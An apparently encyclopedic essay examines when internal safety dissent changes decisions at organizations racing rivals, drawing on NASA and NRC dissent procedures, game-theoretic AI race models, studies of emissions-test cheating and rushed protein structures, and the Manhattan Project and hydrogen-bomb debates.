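# When internal safety dissent changes decisions at organizations racing competitors

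## Internal safety dissent and how to judge its effect

Internal safety dissent is an argument from people inside an organization, or from its official advisers, that a step is too dangerous to take as planned. Engineers have asked managers to postpone rocket launches, scientists have advised governments against building a weapon, and researchers at AI companies have asked for more testing before a release. A person who makes such an argument is an objector. Many of the best-known cases happened during a race, meaning a contest in which an organization's leaders believe they would lose a lot by arriving after a rival. A race increases what the decision-maker expects to lose by waiting. It also lets leaders answer objectors with the futility argument, which is that restraint achieves nothing because a rival will take the same step anyway.

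It is easy to misjudge whether dissent changes decisions under competitive pressure. An organization may change course after a warning, but only because it ran out of money. Another may ignore a warning in March, then rewrite its rules in October because of it.

### Forms of dissent

Researchers on workplace communication define dissent broadly. Helens-Hart's textbook chapter *Organizational Dissent* follows the communication scholar Jeffrey Kassing in describing it as a process in which employees first feel distant from their organization and then express disagreement with it. This would include disagreements that have nothing to do with safety. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* (2007), a staff training course, uses a much narrower definition. The dissenter must have a sound rationale, think the matter important enough for higher management to review, and ask for a recorded decision on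 it. "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it" does not qualify. According to *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023), NASA renamed the procedure Formal Dissent in 2020 and leaves day-to-day disagreements to the projects themselves. Internal safety dissent falls between the two definitions, because it must concern danger but can be as informal as a worried remark in a meeting.

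The mildest form is formal advice, which the recipient may reject. A NASA dissenter can take an objection up the hierarchy as far as the agency's Administrator. Meanwhile, the project manager may "proceed at risk" if the next level of management knows. The dissenter cannot halt the work, but the chief of safety and mission assurance may suspend any operation in an extreme case. Most objectors lack an authority to stop, meaning a recognized power to halt a launch, a drug trial or the training of an AI model.

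Refusing to sign off is a stronger form of dissent. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, employees who help to write or review a draft document can decline to endorse it. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* (2010), the employee writes the objection on a form, the employee's supervisor comments, and the manager in charge of the document records what the agency has done about the objection. The official responsible for signing the document then either signs it or sends it back for more work, so the employee's refusal does not itself block the document. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, distinguishes this procedure from the NRC's "differing professional opinion", which staff use to contest a position the agency has already adopted.

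A petition unites many objectors behind one demand, so managers find it harder to dismiss the concern as one person's eccentricity. An objector who resigns withdraws their labour and, if they explain why, makes the disagreement visible. Objectors can also take their concerns outside the organization, to a regulator, a legislature or the press. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 open letter from current and former employees of AI companies and other researchers, concerned this kind of disclosure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the letter in its discussion of whistleblowers and adds that legal protection is generally stronger for public employees than for private ones. Private companies build most of the AI models in question, so the weaker protection generally applies to their employees. The European Union's AI Act gives people a right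 to complain to a market surveillance authority about infringements.

### Voice and exit

The usual terms for these choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who think an organization is going wrong can try to change it from within (voice) or leave (exit). Advice, refusals to sign and internal petitions are all forms of voice. Disclosure to outsiders is also voice, but to a different audience, and the speaker has often already left or expects to lose the job.

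Hirschman thought that exit, or leaving, relieves discontent that people would otherwise express through voice, or arguing for change from within. There may therefore be less internal argument at an organization whose most worried employees can easily find work elsewhere. Loyalty keeps people in the organization longer, which gives them more time to argue. Critics found the framework hard to apply. The political philosopher Brian Barry complained in 1974 that Hirschman could use loyalty to explain almost any outcome. Barry also denied that people must choose between arguing and leaving.

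Barry was surely right on that second point, at least about safety disputes. An objector can argue for a year, threaten to resign, resign, and then testify in public. The Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Dissent* summarizes research that found a similar pattern. Employees who had disagreed with a supervisor about the same issue at least three times recalled starting with factual appeals and proposed solutions, then going over the supervisor's head or threatening to quit when the supervisor failed to deal with the concern. They were recalling their own conduct, so the actual order of events may have been less neat. Still, a resignation often comes at the end of a long argument, and any effect the dissent had may have come earlier.

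### A scale of outcomes

"Did they listen?" is too loose a question. Six outcomes cover most cases.

| Outcome | What the organization did |
|---|---|
| Step stopped | Gave up the planned step |
| Step delayed | Took the step later than planned |
| Step altered | Took the step in a safer or more limited form |
| Procedure changed afterwards | Took the step as planned, then changed its rules for later ones |
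| No effect | Took the step as planned and changed nothing |
| Objectors punished | Dismissed, demoted or sidelined the people who objected |

Punishment can accompany any of the other five. A manager may adopt an engineer's fix and then leave the engineer off the next project.

The table deliberately omits respectful hearings, which are reasonable to value but are not evidence of influence. Staff and managers whom Harrison interviewed largely agreed that the NRC would keep its dissent procedures even if these never changed a decision, because the agency values giving staff a formal hearing and a response. NRC (2014) surveyed people who had filed differing professional opinions. All nine respondents said that management had heard their views, and seven said that the process had added value to the final decision. The agency sent the survey only to the twelve filers who still worked there,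 so anyone who had left in disgust could not answer.

### Four tests of cause

Political scientists use process tracing to judge causes within a single case, where statistics cannot help. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sorts evidence by how much it can prove. An explanation must pass a hoop test to survive, although passing does not establish it. Passing a smoking-gun test confirms an explanation, while failing one only weakens it somewhat. Applied to dissent, this approach leads to four tests.

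Timing is a hoop test, a necessary but not sufficient condition for showing that dissent changed a decision. The objection must have reached the decision-maker before the decision changed. The relevant date is when leaders made up their minds, which can be weeks before they announce anything.

Minutes that were not meant for publication and name the objection as the reason for a change are about the best evidence available that dissent changed a decision. Minutes that don't mention the objection prove much less, since organizations keep poor files. The NRC Office of the Inspector General found that the agency tracked and retained its non-concurrence forms inconsistently, although it regarded them as key decision-making documents. Some AI companies now promise to keep such records. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's commitment to document reports to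 its internal safety advisory group, along with the group's decisions and reasoning.

The change may also have had another cause that would have been enough on its own. If a budget cut would have ended the programme anyway, the scientists who opposed it may have changed nothing. But in a 2019 addendum to his article, Collier credits the political scientist Sherry Zaks with showing that rival explanations do not always exclude one another. It is often more useful to ask how much of the change the other cause can explain.

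The last test is to compare the case with a similar one in which nobody dissented, ideally one where the same organization faced the same kind of decision and the same rival. Close matches are rare. Collier sees great value in small matched comparisons but thinks they urgently need to be supported by evidence from within each case.

An invented example shows how to apply the tests. Two firms are racing to sell a new kind of home battery, and one of them plans to launch on 1 April. On 3 March an engineer there warns in a memo that the batteries may catch fire if they charge below freezing, and asks for cold-weather tests. On 10 March the managers move the launch to 13 May. The firm runs the cold-weather tests and adds software that prevents charging in the cold.

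- **Timing.** The memo came a week before the decision, and no earlier schedule contains the new date. The claim that dissent mattered survives. Had the engineer written on 12 March, it would have failed here.
- **Written record.** The minutes of 10 March give two reasons for the delay: the tests that the engineer had asked for, and a late shipment of connectors.
- **Other causes.** The missing connectors would have held up the launch until 22 April whatever the engineer did. They cannot explain the other three weeks, or the new software.
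- **Comparison.** A year earlier a late shipment had held up an older model. Nobody raised a safety concern, and the firm started selling as soon as the parts arrived, without extra tests. It had no rival then, so it was under less pressure to hurry and still did not use the time for testing.

It is fair to credit the engineer's dissent with three weeks of the six-week delay and with a change to the product. A newspaper might have reported that a whistleblower halted the launch, while the firm's lawyers might have attributed the delay to a late supplier.

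### Two biases in the record

Failed warnings are easier to find than successful ones, because disasters bring investigators who take sworn testimony and publish the memos, while a warning that worked usually leads to no inquiry. NASA's training course states that the agency has numerous examples of dissent that made missions safer, but the two cases it then names are the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, in which dissenting views did not reach the right decision-makers. Harrison ran into the same problem at the NRC, where staff make thousands of decisions a year and settle some disagreements in ordinary conversation. He reported that the number of disagreements settled this way was "not measurable".

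One remedy is to examine every objection of a certain kind, regardless of its outcome. The NRC's *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (2002) reports a panel's review of all 47 formal objections that the agency had received and processed since 1994. The panel selected 16 as possible grounds for recognizing the employee, then dropped three as not significant enough. Six of the remaining filers had already received adequate recognition, and the panel proposed awards for two others and letters of commendation for five. Both objections behind the proposed awards had led to changed and improved regulatory decisions. At least two of the 47 objections therefore changed decisions, but the panel was looking for people to reward and did not count every changed decision. The figure also does not carry over easily to a company in a race, since a regulator has no competitors.

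Even complete files omit objections that people never raised. In the NRC's 2014 account, 18 percent of staff worried that using the procedure could harm their careers, and another 46 percent were unsure. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single government-led effort to build artificial general intelligence, recommends dissent channels like those at the NRC and the State Department, but warns that fear of retaliation has often deterred people from using them.

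The other bias comes from leaders' accounts of their own reasons. A minister who cancels a weapon because it costs too much may prefer to credit the scientists who called it immoral. A chief executive who gave way to the safety team may blame a technical problem, because admitting the team's influence would encourage future objectors and might be used in a lawsuit. Objectors also have reasons to remember their influence as greater, or their defeat as more complete, than it was. Documents written in the days before the decision, when nobody knew the outcome, deserve more trust than memoirs.

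### When the objector is wrong

None of these tests shows whether an objection was correct, and dissent can change a decision for the worse. In the battery example, the engineer's memo would still have delayed the firm by three weeks if the cold-weather tests had found no fault.

Officials who handle objections complain about this often. In Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, said that staff used the formal procedures about ten times a year or fewer, the agency had been slow to resolve these disputes, and many were "not all that safety significant". Settling a refusal to endorse a draft used to take 59 business days, and the NRC now aims for 11 to 15. King was defending a reform that Congress and the White House had pressed on the agency to speed up licensing, so he had a reason to stress the waste.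 Hyde and colleagues describe a related problem at NASA, where the mere threat of a formal dissent can delay a project's decisions.

Delay can also cause deaths. If a safety committee halts a drug trial on a false alarm, patients go without a medicine that works, and nobody investigates those deaths as a disaster. The objector and the manager are usually both guessing when they argue, so much depends on who has the burden of proof. A rule, written or not, determines whether the objector must show danger to stop the work or the manager must show safety to continue it.

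## How competition raises the price of caution

Suppose a company has a product ready to launch and an objector asks it to wait. Delay pays when

p × r × H × (1 − q) > L

Here p is the chance that the product causes serious harm if the company launches now, and r is the fraction by which delay would reduce p, for instance by leaving time for tests. H is the harm, in dollars, that the decision-maker counts. L is what the decision-maker expects to lose by waiting, and q is the chance that a rival will cause the same harm anyway. This is only an illustration, since managers rarely know any of these numbers well, but it shows that a rival affects the calculation by raising both L and q.

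Suppose p is 2 percent, r is 0.5, H is $10 billion and L is $80 million. If no rival could cause the harm, q is 0 and waiting averts an expected $100 million of harm, so the company should wait. If there is an even chance that a rival will cause the harm anyway, waiting averts only an expected $50 million and the company should launch, even though the product is just as dangerous. The company should launch whenever q is above 0.2, so the objector can lose the argument even when managers think a rival probably won't cause the harm.

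This discount applies to harm to the world, but not to the company's own liability. Restraint does not protect a river that a rival would poison anyway, but a company that poisons it will still have to pay. A court is unlikely to excuse the company because a rival was about to do the same. Suppose the company would bear $7 billion of the $10 billion through compensation, fines and lost sales, and other people would bear the rest. With q at 0.5, waiting averts $70 million of the company's own losses and $15 million of harm to others. The total is $85 million, so the company should wait after all.

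An objector can try to change four things:

- **The evidence of danger.** A test result can raise p, and a workable fix can raise r.
- **Who bears the harm.** A liability law or an insurance contract can make managers count harm that they would otherwise ignore, which raises H.
- **What rivals do.** If competitors hold back too, perhaps under an agreement, q falls.
- **The price of delay.** L may be much smaller than the sales department believes.

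### The futility argument

In its strongest form, the futility argument sets q at 1. The left side of the inequality is then zero however dangerous the step is, so new evidence of danger cannot change the decision. A chief executive can therefore agree with everything the safety team says about the risk and still go ahead. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, attribute versions of the argument to the investor Marc Andreessen, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Tyler Cowen. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, disputes the argument, which it summarizes as "if we don't build it, then they will".

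The argument that a rival will go ahead anyway works only if the rival would cause the same harm, not just make the same product. If two airlines fly unsafe planes, each endangers its own passengers, so either can save lives by grounding its fleet even if the other keeps flying, unless the passengers switch airlines. The argument is much stronger for a harm that can happen only once, such as a catastrophe that would ruin everyone. Even then, if the rival is a year behind, holding back leaves a year to prepare.

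It also treats the rival's conduct as fixed. The rival's managers are probably making the same calculation, with this company's haste as their evidence.

### The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

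A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so the team does not mind who wins when e is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own. If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, a team that cuts its safety s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/μ. The loss is the added risk of disaster when the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n because each of the n teams is equally likely to win. The gain equals the loss at s = μ/(en), where the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least en, the teams choose complete safety.

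In this calculation, all the teams end up with the same safety level, so a disaster is equally likely whoever wins. A team that gives up the race therefore does nothing to prevent one, which is the futility argument.

There are similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 2, they give these risks of disaster:

| Whose capability the teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
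|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity between them make a disaster more likely. More surprisingly, so does knowledge of rivals' progress. A leading team that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead, while a team without that information has no particular reason to do so.

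There are exceptions. Adding teams can make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. With μ (the importance of capability) at 10 and e (enmity) at 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 percent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. When both μ and e are low, the race can be safer if teams know everyone's capability than if they know only their own.

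The percentages mean little because they depend on invented units. The teams also choose their safety level only once, cannot react to one another, and cannot be sued. The model is more useful for showing the direction of each effect, though later work has challenged the direction it gives for the effect of information.

### Shared harm and watchful rivals

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team considers the full harm of a disaster, but a real company considers only the harm it would suffer itself. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Each lab keeps the whole benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. In an illustrative calibration, the labs get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months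 if a common rule set their research effort. A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than the rule would, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

In Gan's main case, the labs rush mostly because they want to win the prize, and less because they neglect harm. This result calls for caution because Gan set the strength of the incentive to win so that the labs would race at a pace assumed in advance.

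Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence. In their model, once the number of firms passes a critical level, they race even though reaching the goal has negative expected value for them. In a related result from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe that would hit every competitor has no effect on when each one decides to move. If a rival is going to move anyway, a company that waits faces the same risk of catastrophe and gives up its chance at the prize.

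Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful, because the two firms in their model can watch each other and change speed at any time. Disaster becomes possible once AI capabilities exceed a steadily rising safety threshold, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and a firm whose capabilities exceed the threshold by too much pauses out of self-interest. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or pausing can be an equilibrium, so the outcome depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do.

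If Fudenberg and Koh are right, evidence that convinces both companies of a grave danger can slow both of them without any agreement, even if neither cares about anyone else. In that case, the futility argument against objectors fails because the rival has its own reasons to stop.

They also disagree with the 2013 model about secrecy. When firms can hide their progress for a while, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before the other responds. The two results assume different kinds of race. If each team decides only once, knowing that a rival is close can only tempt it to cut corners, but in a long race the same knowledge lets each firm check that the other is holding back.

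Publishing evidence of danger may also reveal to a rival that it is falling behind. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that can publicly warn about a dangerous capability it has found. The warning helps defenders prepare, but the rival may infer that the lab is ahead and speed up. Labs with a valuable lead therefore keep quiet more often. If the only reward for speaking is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt everyone, voluntary warnings still reduce the expected risk, because a lab would otherwise have no reason to warn. Outside rewards for reporting can remove this guarantee. These results apply to public warnings, since a rival cannot infer anything from a memo that stays inside the company.

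### Experiments with people and with language models

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put 338 people recruited online into two-player races. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize but could then lose everything. The probability of that loss rose with the winner's share of Unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

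The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that cautious people would play more safely than bold ones. Neither prediction held up. Unsafe play was instead associated with what the other player did. For a player who had just chosen Safe in a level race, the odds of switching to Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe.

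The evidence on falling behind is weaker, despite the title. Players who were ahead tended to choose Unsafe less often, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Fernández Domingos and Han also looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without one. It does suggest that a rival's visible corner-cutting may sway people more than a change in their own risk, so an objector who has only risk estimates to offer may struggle to persuade them.

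Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven AI language models play the same game and a version of it with up to five players. Adding players did not consistently make the models play more or less safely, and the patterns differed between models. Some models could state the rules but did not keep track of the state of the race, so the results are poor evidence about how companies would behave.

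### Car inspections and protein structures

Field studies can measure how competition affects care when real money or careers are at stake. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests from 11,423 private stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. Because the state fixes the price of a test, stations cannot attract drivers by charging less, but they can do so by passing cars that should fail. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return the next year, and those who left took their repair business with them.

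Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles was associated with an increase of 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points in the pass rate, which averaged 93 percent. Because only 7 percent of cars failed, that increase amounts to roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed.

Crowded neighbourhoods may differ in other ways, such as the cars people drive, so Bennett and colleagues controlled for make, model, age, mileage and area. They also found that stations that tested only their own organization's fleet, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours. Competition did not lead stations to pass more luxury cars, whose owners are less inclined to shop around, and it had little effect on cars from 2001 onwards, for which stricter test rules made cheating harder. New stations, which had to win customers from established ones, responded most strongly.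 These results are hard to attribute to anything but competition. Carmakers may behave similarly. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that linked fierce competition to more cheating on emissions.

Structural biologists race to work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, because most of the credit goes to whoever publishes first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied 20,434 protein structures in a public database that scores how well each one fits the experimental data. They estimated each project's potential by predicting, from the protein's known features, how often other scientists would cite its structure.

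High-potential projects were over 60 percent more likely to be in a race than low-potential ones. Scientists finished them about two and a half months sooner, but the results were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, so quality tended to be lowest for the structures that mattered most to other researchers.

Quality might also be lower for important proteins because they are harder to work on. To separate difficulty from haste, Hill and Stein compared ordinary laboratories with structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to map many proteins and who care less about publishing first. In these groups too, quality was lower for more important proteins, but the decline was less steep. Hill and Stein attribute the difference, 0.4 standard deviations, to competition. In a separate survey experiment, they randomly varied how much competition scientists believed they faced.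 Scientists who expected more competition said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks.

Haste also wasted money. Other teams eventually produced better versions of most of the poor structures, but they usually had to repeat the whole experiment, at about $120,000 each time. These repeats have cost an estimated $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971.

In Hill and Stein's *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), teams that lost a race received 21 percent fewer citations than the winners. In their 2023 draft, the losing teams were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish at all. Coming second was therefore a real loss, but far from a total one. An objector in another field could look for a similar figure, since managers who assume that the winner takes all will set L far too high.

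### When customers punish danger

The emissions stations were lenient because their customers wanted leniency. A driver gains from a lax smog test, since other people breathe most of the fumes, but has good reason to avoid a lax brake test. Competition should reward careful firms when customers bear the danger themselves and can see it.

Bennett and colleagues cite research in which firms under strong competition risk losing customers over poor health outcomes, late deliveries or empty shelves. But the evidence is mixed even for stock levels, which are easy to observe. Car dealers and supermarkets hold more stock when they face more competitors, while other studies of factories and retailers found the opposite.

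Who chooses the supplier seems to matter a great deal. A company that issues bonds pays for its own credit rating and wants a high one. When a third agency entered the market, ratings rose and became less accurate. Competing transplant centres exaggerated how ill their patients were to move them up the waiting list for livers, as each patient would have wanted. The exaggeration had almost no net effect on patients' health, because the rival centres' responses led to the same outcome as if everyone had been honest.

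Customers who punish danger give a manager more reason to wait. They lower L, because a rushed product wins fewer sales, and they increase the losses the company would bear whatever its rivals did. But customers can only punish what they can see. They notice late deliveries and empty shelves at once, while they may be unable to tell a product with a one-in-fifty chance of disaster from a safe one until the disaster happens.

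## The atomic and hydrogen bombs: cautious advice overruled

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, began as a race against Germany. Many of its scientists joined because they feared Hitler would get the weapon first. By the end of 1944 it was clear that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, but the Americans continued theirs.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the project's Los Alamos laboratory, asked to leave. He had already been shaken in March 1944, when General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, said over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

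Four decades after he left the bomb project, Rotblat listed the reasons his colleagues had given for staying in *Rotblat Account*. The most common was curiosity about whether their calculations would prove right, and these scientists thought any debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some expected the bomb to save American lives in the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Most scientists, in his view, were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

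Rotblat's departure was, in Hirschman's terms, exit without voice, and it put no pressure on anyone. Security officers had compiled a file accusing him of spying. The intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless but forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. The agreed story was that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland.

### The Franck Report and the Scientific Panel

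By the spring of 1945 the argument was about how to use the bomb. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson on atomic policy, recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The physicist Arthur Compton reported this to the project's Chicago laboratory. Seven scientists there, led by James Franck, finished a reply on 11 June.

Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly because other countries already knew the basic physics. Those countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. A surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust the United States needed for an international agreement, and an arms race would begin by the next morning. Franck and colleagues proposed first demonstrating the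 bomb to representatives of all the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States might still use it against Japan afterwards if the United Nations and the American public approved.

The Franck Report also had an argument for readers who thought international control was unrealistic. If an arms race was inevitable, the United States should want it to start as late as possible, because in five or six years the country could build a large stockpile. Rivals would also join the race more reluctantly if they had to guess whether the bomb worked. But Stimson was thinking about the current war, and he believed that the shock of the bomb would save many more lives than it took.

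Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with an assistant. Compton attached a note objecting that the report ignored the lives the bomb would save, and that the world would have no adequate warning about the next war if nobody used the bomb in this one. It is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report. Eugene Rabinowitch, its main writer, later recalled feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall".

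The Interim Committee had a Scientific Panel made up of Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. On 16 June, the panel's *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) acknowledged that scientists disagreed. But the panel could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and wrote that "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use". It also recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon beforehand. The history published by OSTI, the US energy department's technical information office, records that on 21 June the Interim Committee agreed with the panel about using the bomb. The committee thought it enough for President Harry Truman to mention a new kind of weapon to the Soviet Union at the coming Potsdam conference.

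The Chicago scientists had therefore lost the argument among scientists before it reached the politicians. Stimson may not have wanted advice on the matter. The committee's secretary, R. Gordon Arneson, recalled in *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview* (Arneson and Johnson, 1990) that Stimson did not ask its members whether to use the bomb, because he considered this a question for himself and General George Marshall to take to the President. In another interview, in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Arneson credited the Franck Report and other contributions from scientists with raising the question anyway. If so, the scientists got the question onto the agenda, but the committee had already answered it on 1 June and gave the same answer three weeks later.

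### Szilard's petition and the Chicago poll

Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's group who had first thought of the nuclear chain reaction, wanted to reach Truman directly. That spring he had taken a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, who refused to pass it on. In July he turned to a petition, which in its first draft opposed any use of the bomb. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Szilard and 69 others in Chicago signed it.

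Another 67 people signed a related statement at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes how military authorities stopped the petition from circulating there because it implied that a usable bomb existed. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to circulate the petition, saying that scientists had no business meddling in politics this way.

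In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, Howard Gest traced what happened next. He had signed a petition at Oak Ridge, but he worked from files in the National Archives.

- **19 July:** Szilard gave the signed sheets to Compton, who passed them to Colonel Kenneth Nichols.
- **25 July:** Nichols sent them to Groves.
- **1 August:** Groves's office delivered them to Stimson's office while Truman was still abroad. Stimson's assistant, George Harrison, put them in the secret file.
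- **6 August:** The United States bombed Hiroshima.

Nichols had recommended sending the papers on to the President, partly because this would encourage scientists to keep to official channels. According to a 1946 War Department memorandum, nobody did so because the proper authorities had already settled the question and the scientists had been free to express their views through the Scientific Panel. The panel had rejected those views, but because it existed, officials could argue that the petitioners had already had a hearing.

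The petition would probably have failed even if Truman had read it. Ralph Bard, the under-secretary of the Navy, sat on the Interim Committee and opposed using the bomb without warning. He resigned on 1 July and got a meeting with Truman, where he told him that the naval blockade had made an invasion of Japan unnecessary. Truman assured him that he had considered the matter carefully, and did not change the plan. Truman later told his adviser Clark Clifford that he had also considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough.

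Officials had evidence of what the Chicago scientists thought. In July 1945 their laboratory's director held a secret ballot. In *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, Daniels (1945) reported 150 votes from about two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections he polled.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would bring surrender fastest at the lowest human cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
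| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

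Nichols told Groves that the results generally supported the existing plans. In his memoirs, he added the top two rows and concluded that 61 percent had favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. In 1960, *U.S. News & World Report* instead added the second and third rows and found that 72 percent had wanted a demonstration first. The ballot never defined a "military demonstration", so both sides could count the 69 people who chose it as supporters. Only the first option, with 23 votes, was compatible with the actual plan, which was to attack without warning.

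### The 1949 advice against the hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei. A hydrogen bomb, which scientists in the 1940s called the Super, uses an atomic bomb to ignite the fusion of light nuclei such as deuterium, a form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap, and adding more of it makes a bigger explosion, with no natural limit.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York pointed out that most atomic scientists had predicted in 1945 that this would take four or five years. It took four years and six weeks, yet nearly everyone in Washington was astonished. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, urged his colleagues to make a "quantum jump" to the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb. He suggested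 an effort as large, if necessary, as the one that had produced the first atomic bombs.

At Strauss's request, the commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, a group of eminent scientists and engineers chaired by Oppenheimer. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, the commission almost always followed the committee's advice on technical matters. All nine members except Glenn Seaborg, who was in Europe, met on 29 and 30 October.

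The General Advisory Committee (1949) agreed unanimously that it would be wrong to commit the country to an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", although its members gave it a better than even chance of success within five years. In the same report, they still called for more atomic bombs for battlefield use and for work on "boosters", which use a little fusion fuel to make an atomic bomb more efficient.

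They disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six members, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, wrote that the country should never build the weapon, which "might become a weapon of genocide". To the argument that the Russians might build one anyway, they replied that an American programme would not deter them, and that if the Russians ever used a Super, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They also thought the United States could set an example by holding back.

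Fermi and the physicist I. I. Rabi wrote a separate statement calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted to invite other nations to join in a pledge not to develop it. The pledge would not require inspectors, since a country could probably detect a rival's test from a distance. Fermi and Rabi still thought American restraint should depend on the Soviet response.

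These objectors had not always been so opposed to the Super. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows that Oppenheimer and Fermi supported work on the weapon during the war, turned against it in late 1945, and supported it again from 1947. Strauss used this history, reminding Truman that the Scientific Panel of 1945, some of whose members now advised against the Super, had called fusion reactions one of the most important subjects to study.

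### From the commission to the President

The Atomic Energy Commission's memorandum *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), which reached Truman on 9 November, shows that the commissioners were divided too. The chairman, David Lilienthal, and two colleagues, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth, recommended against developing the weapon at that time. Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control first. If that failed, or seemed unlikely to succeed quickly, they would go ahead, provided the Defense Department agreed.

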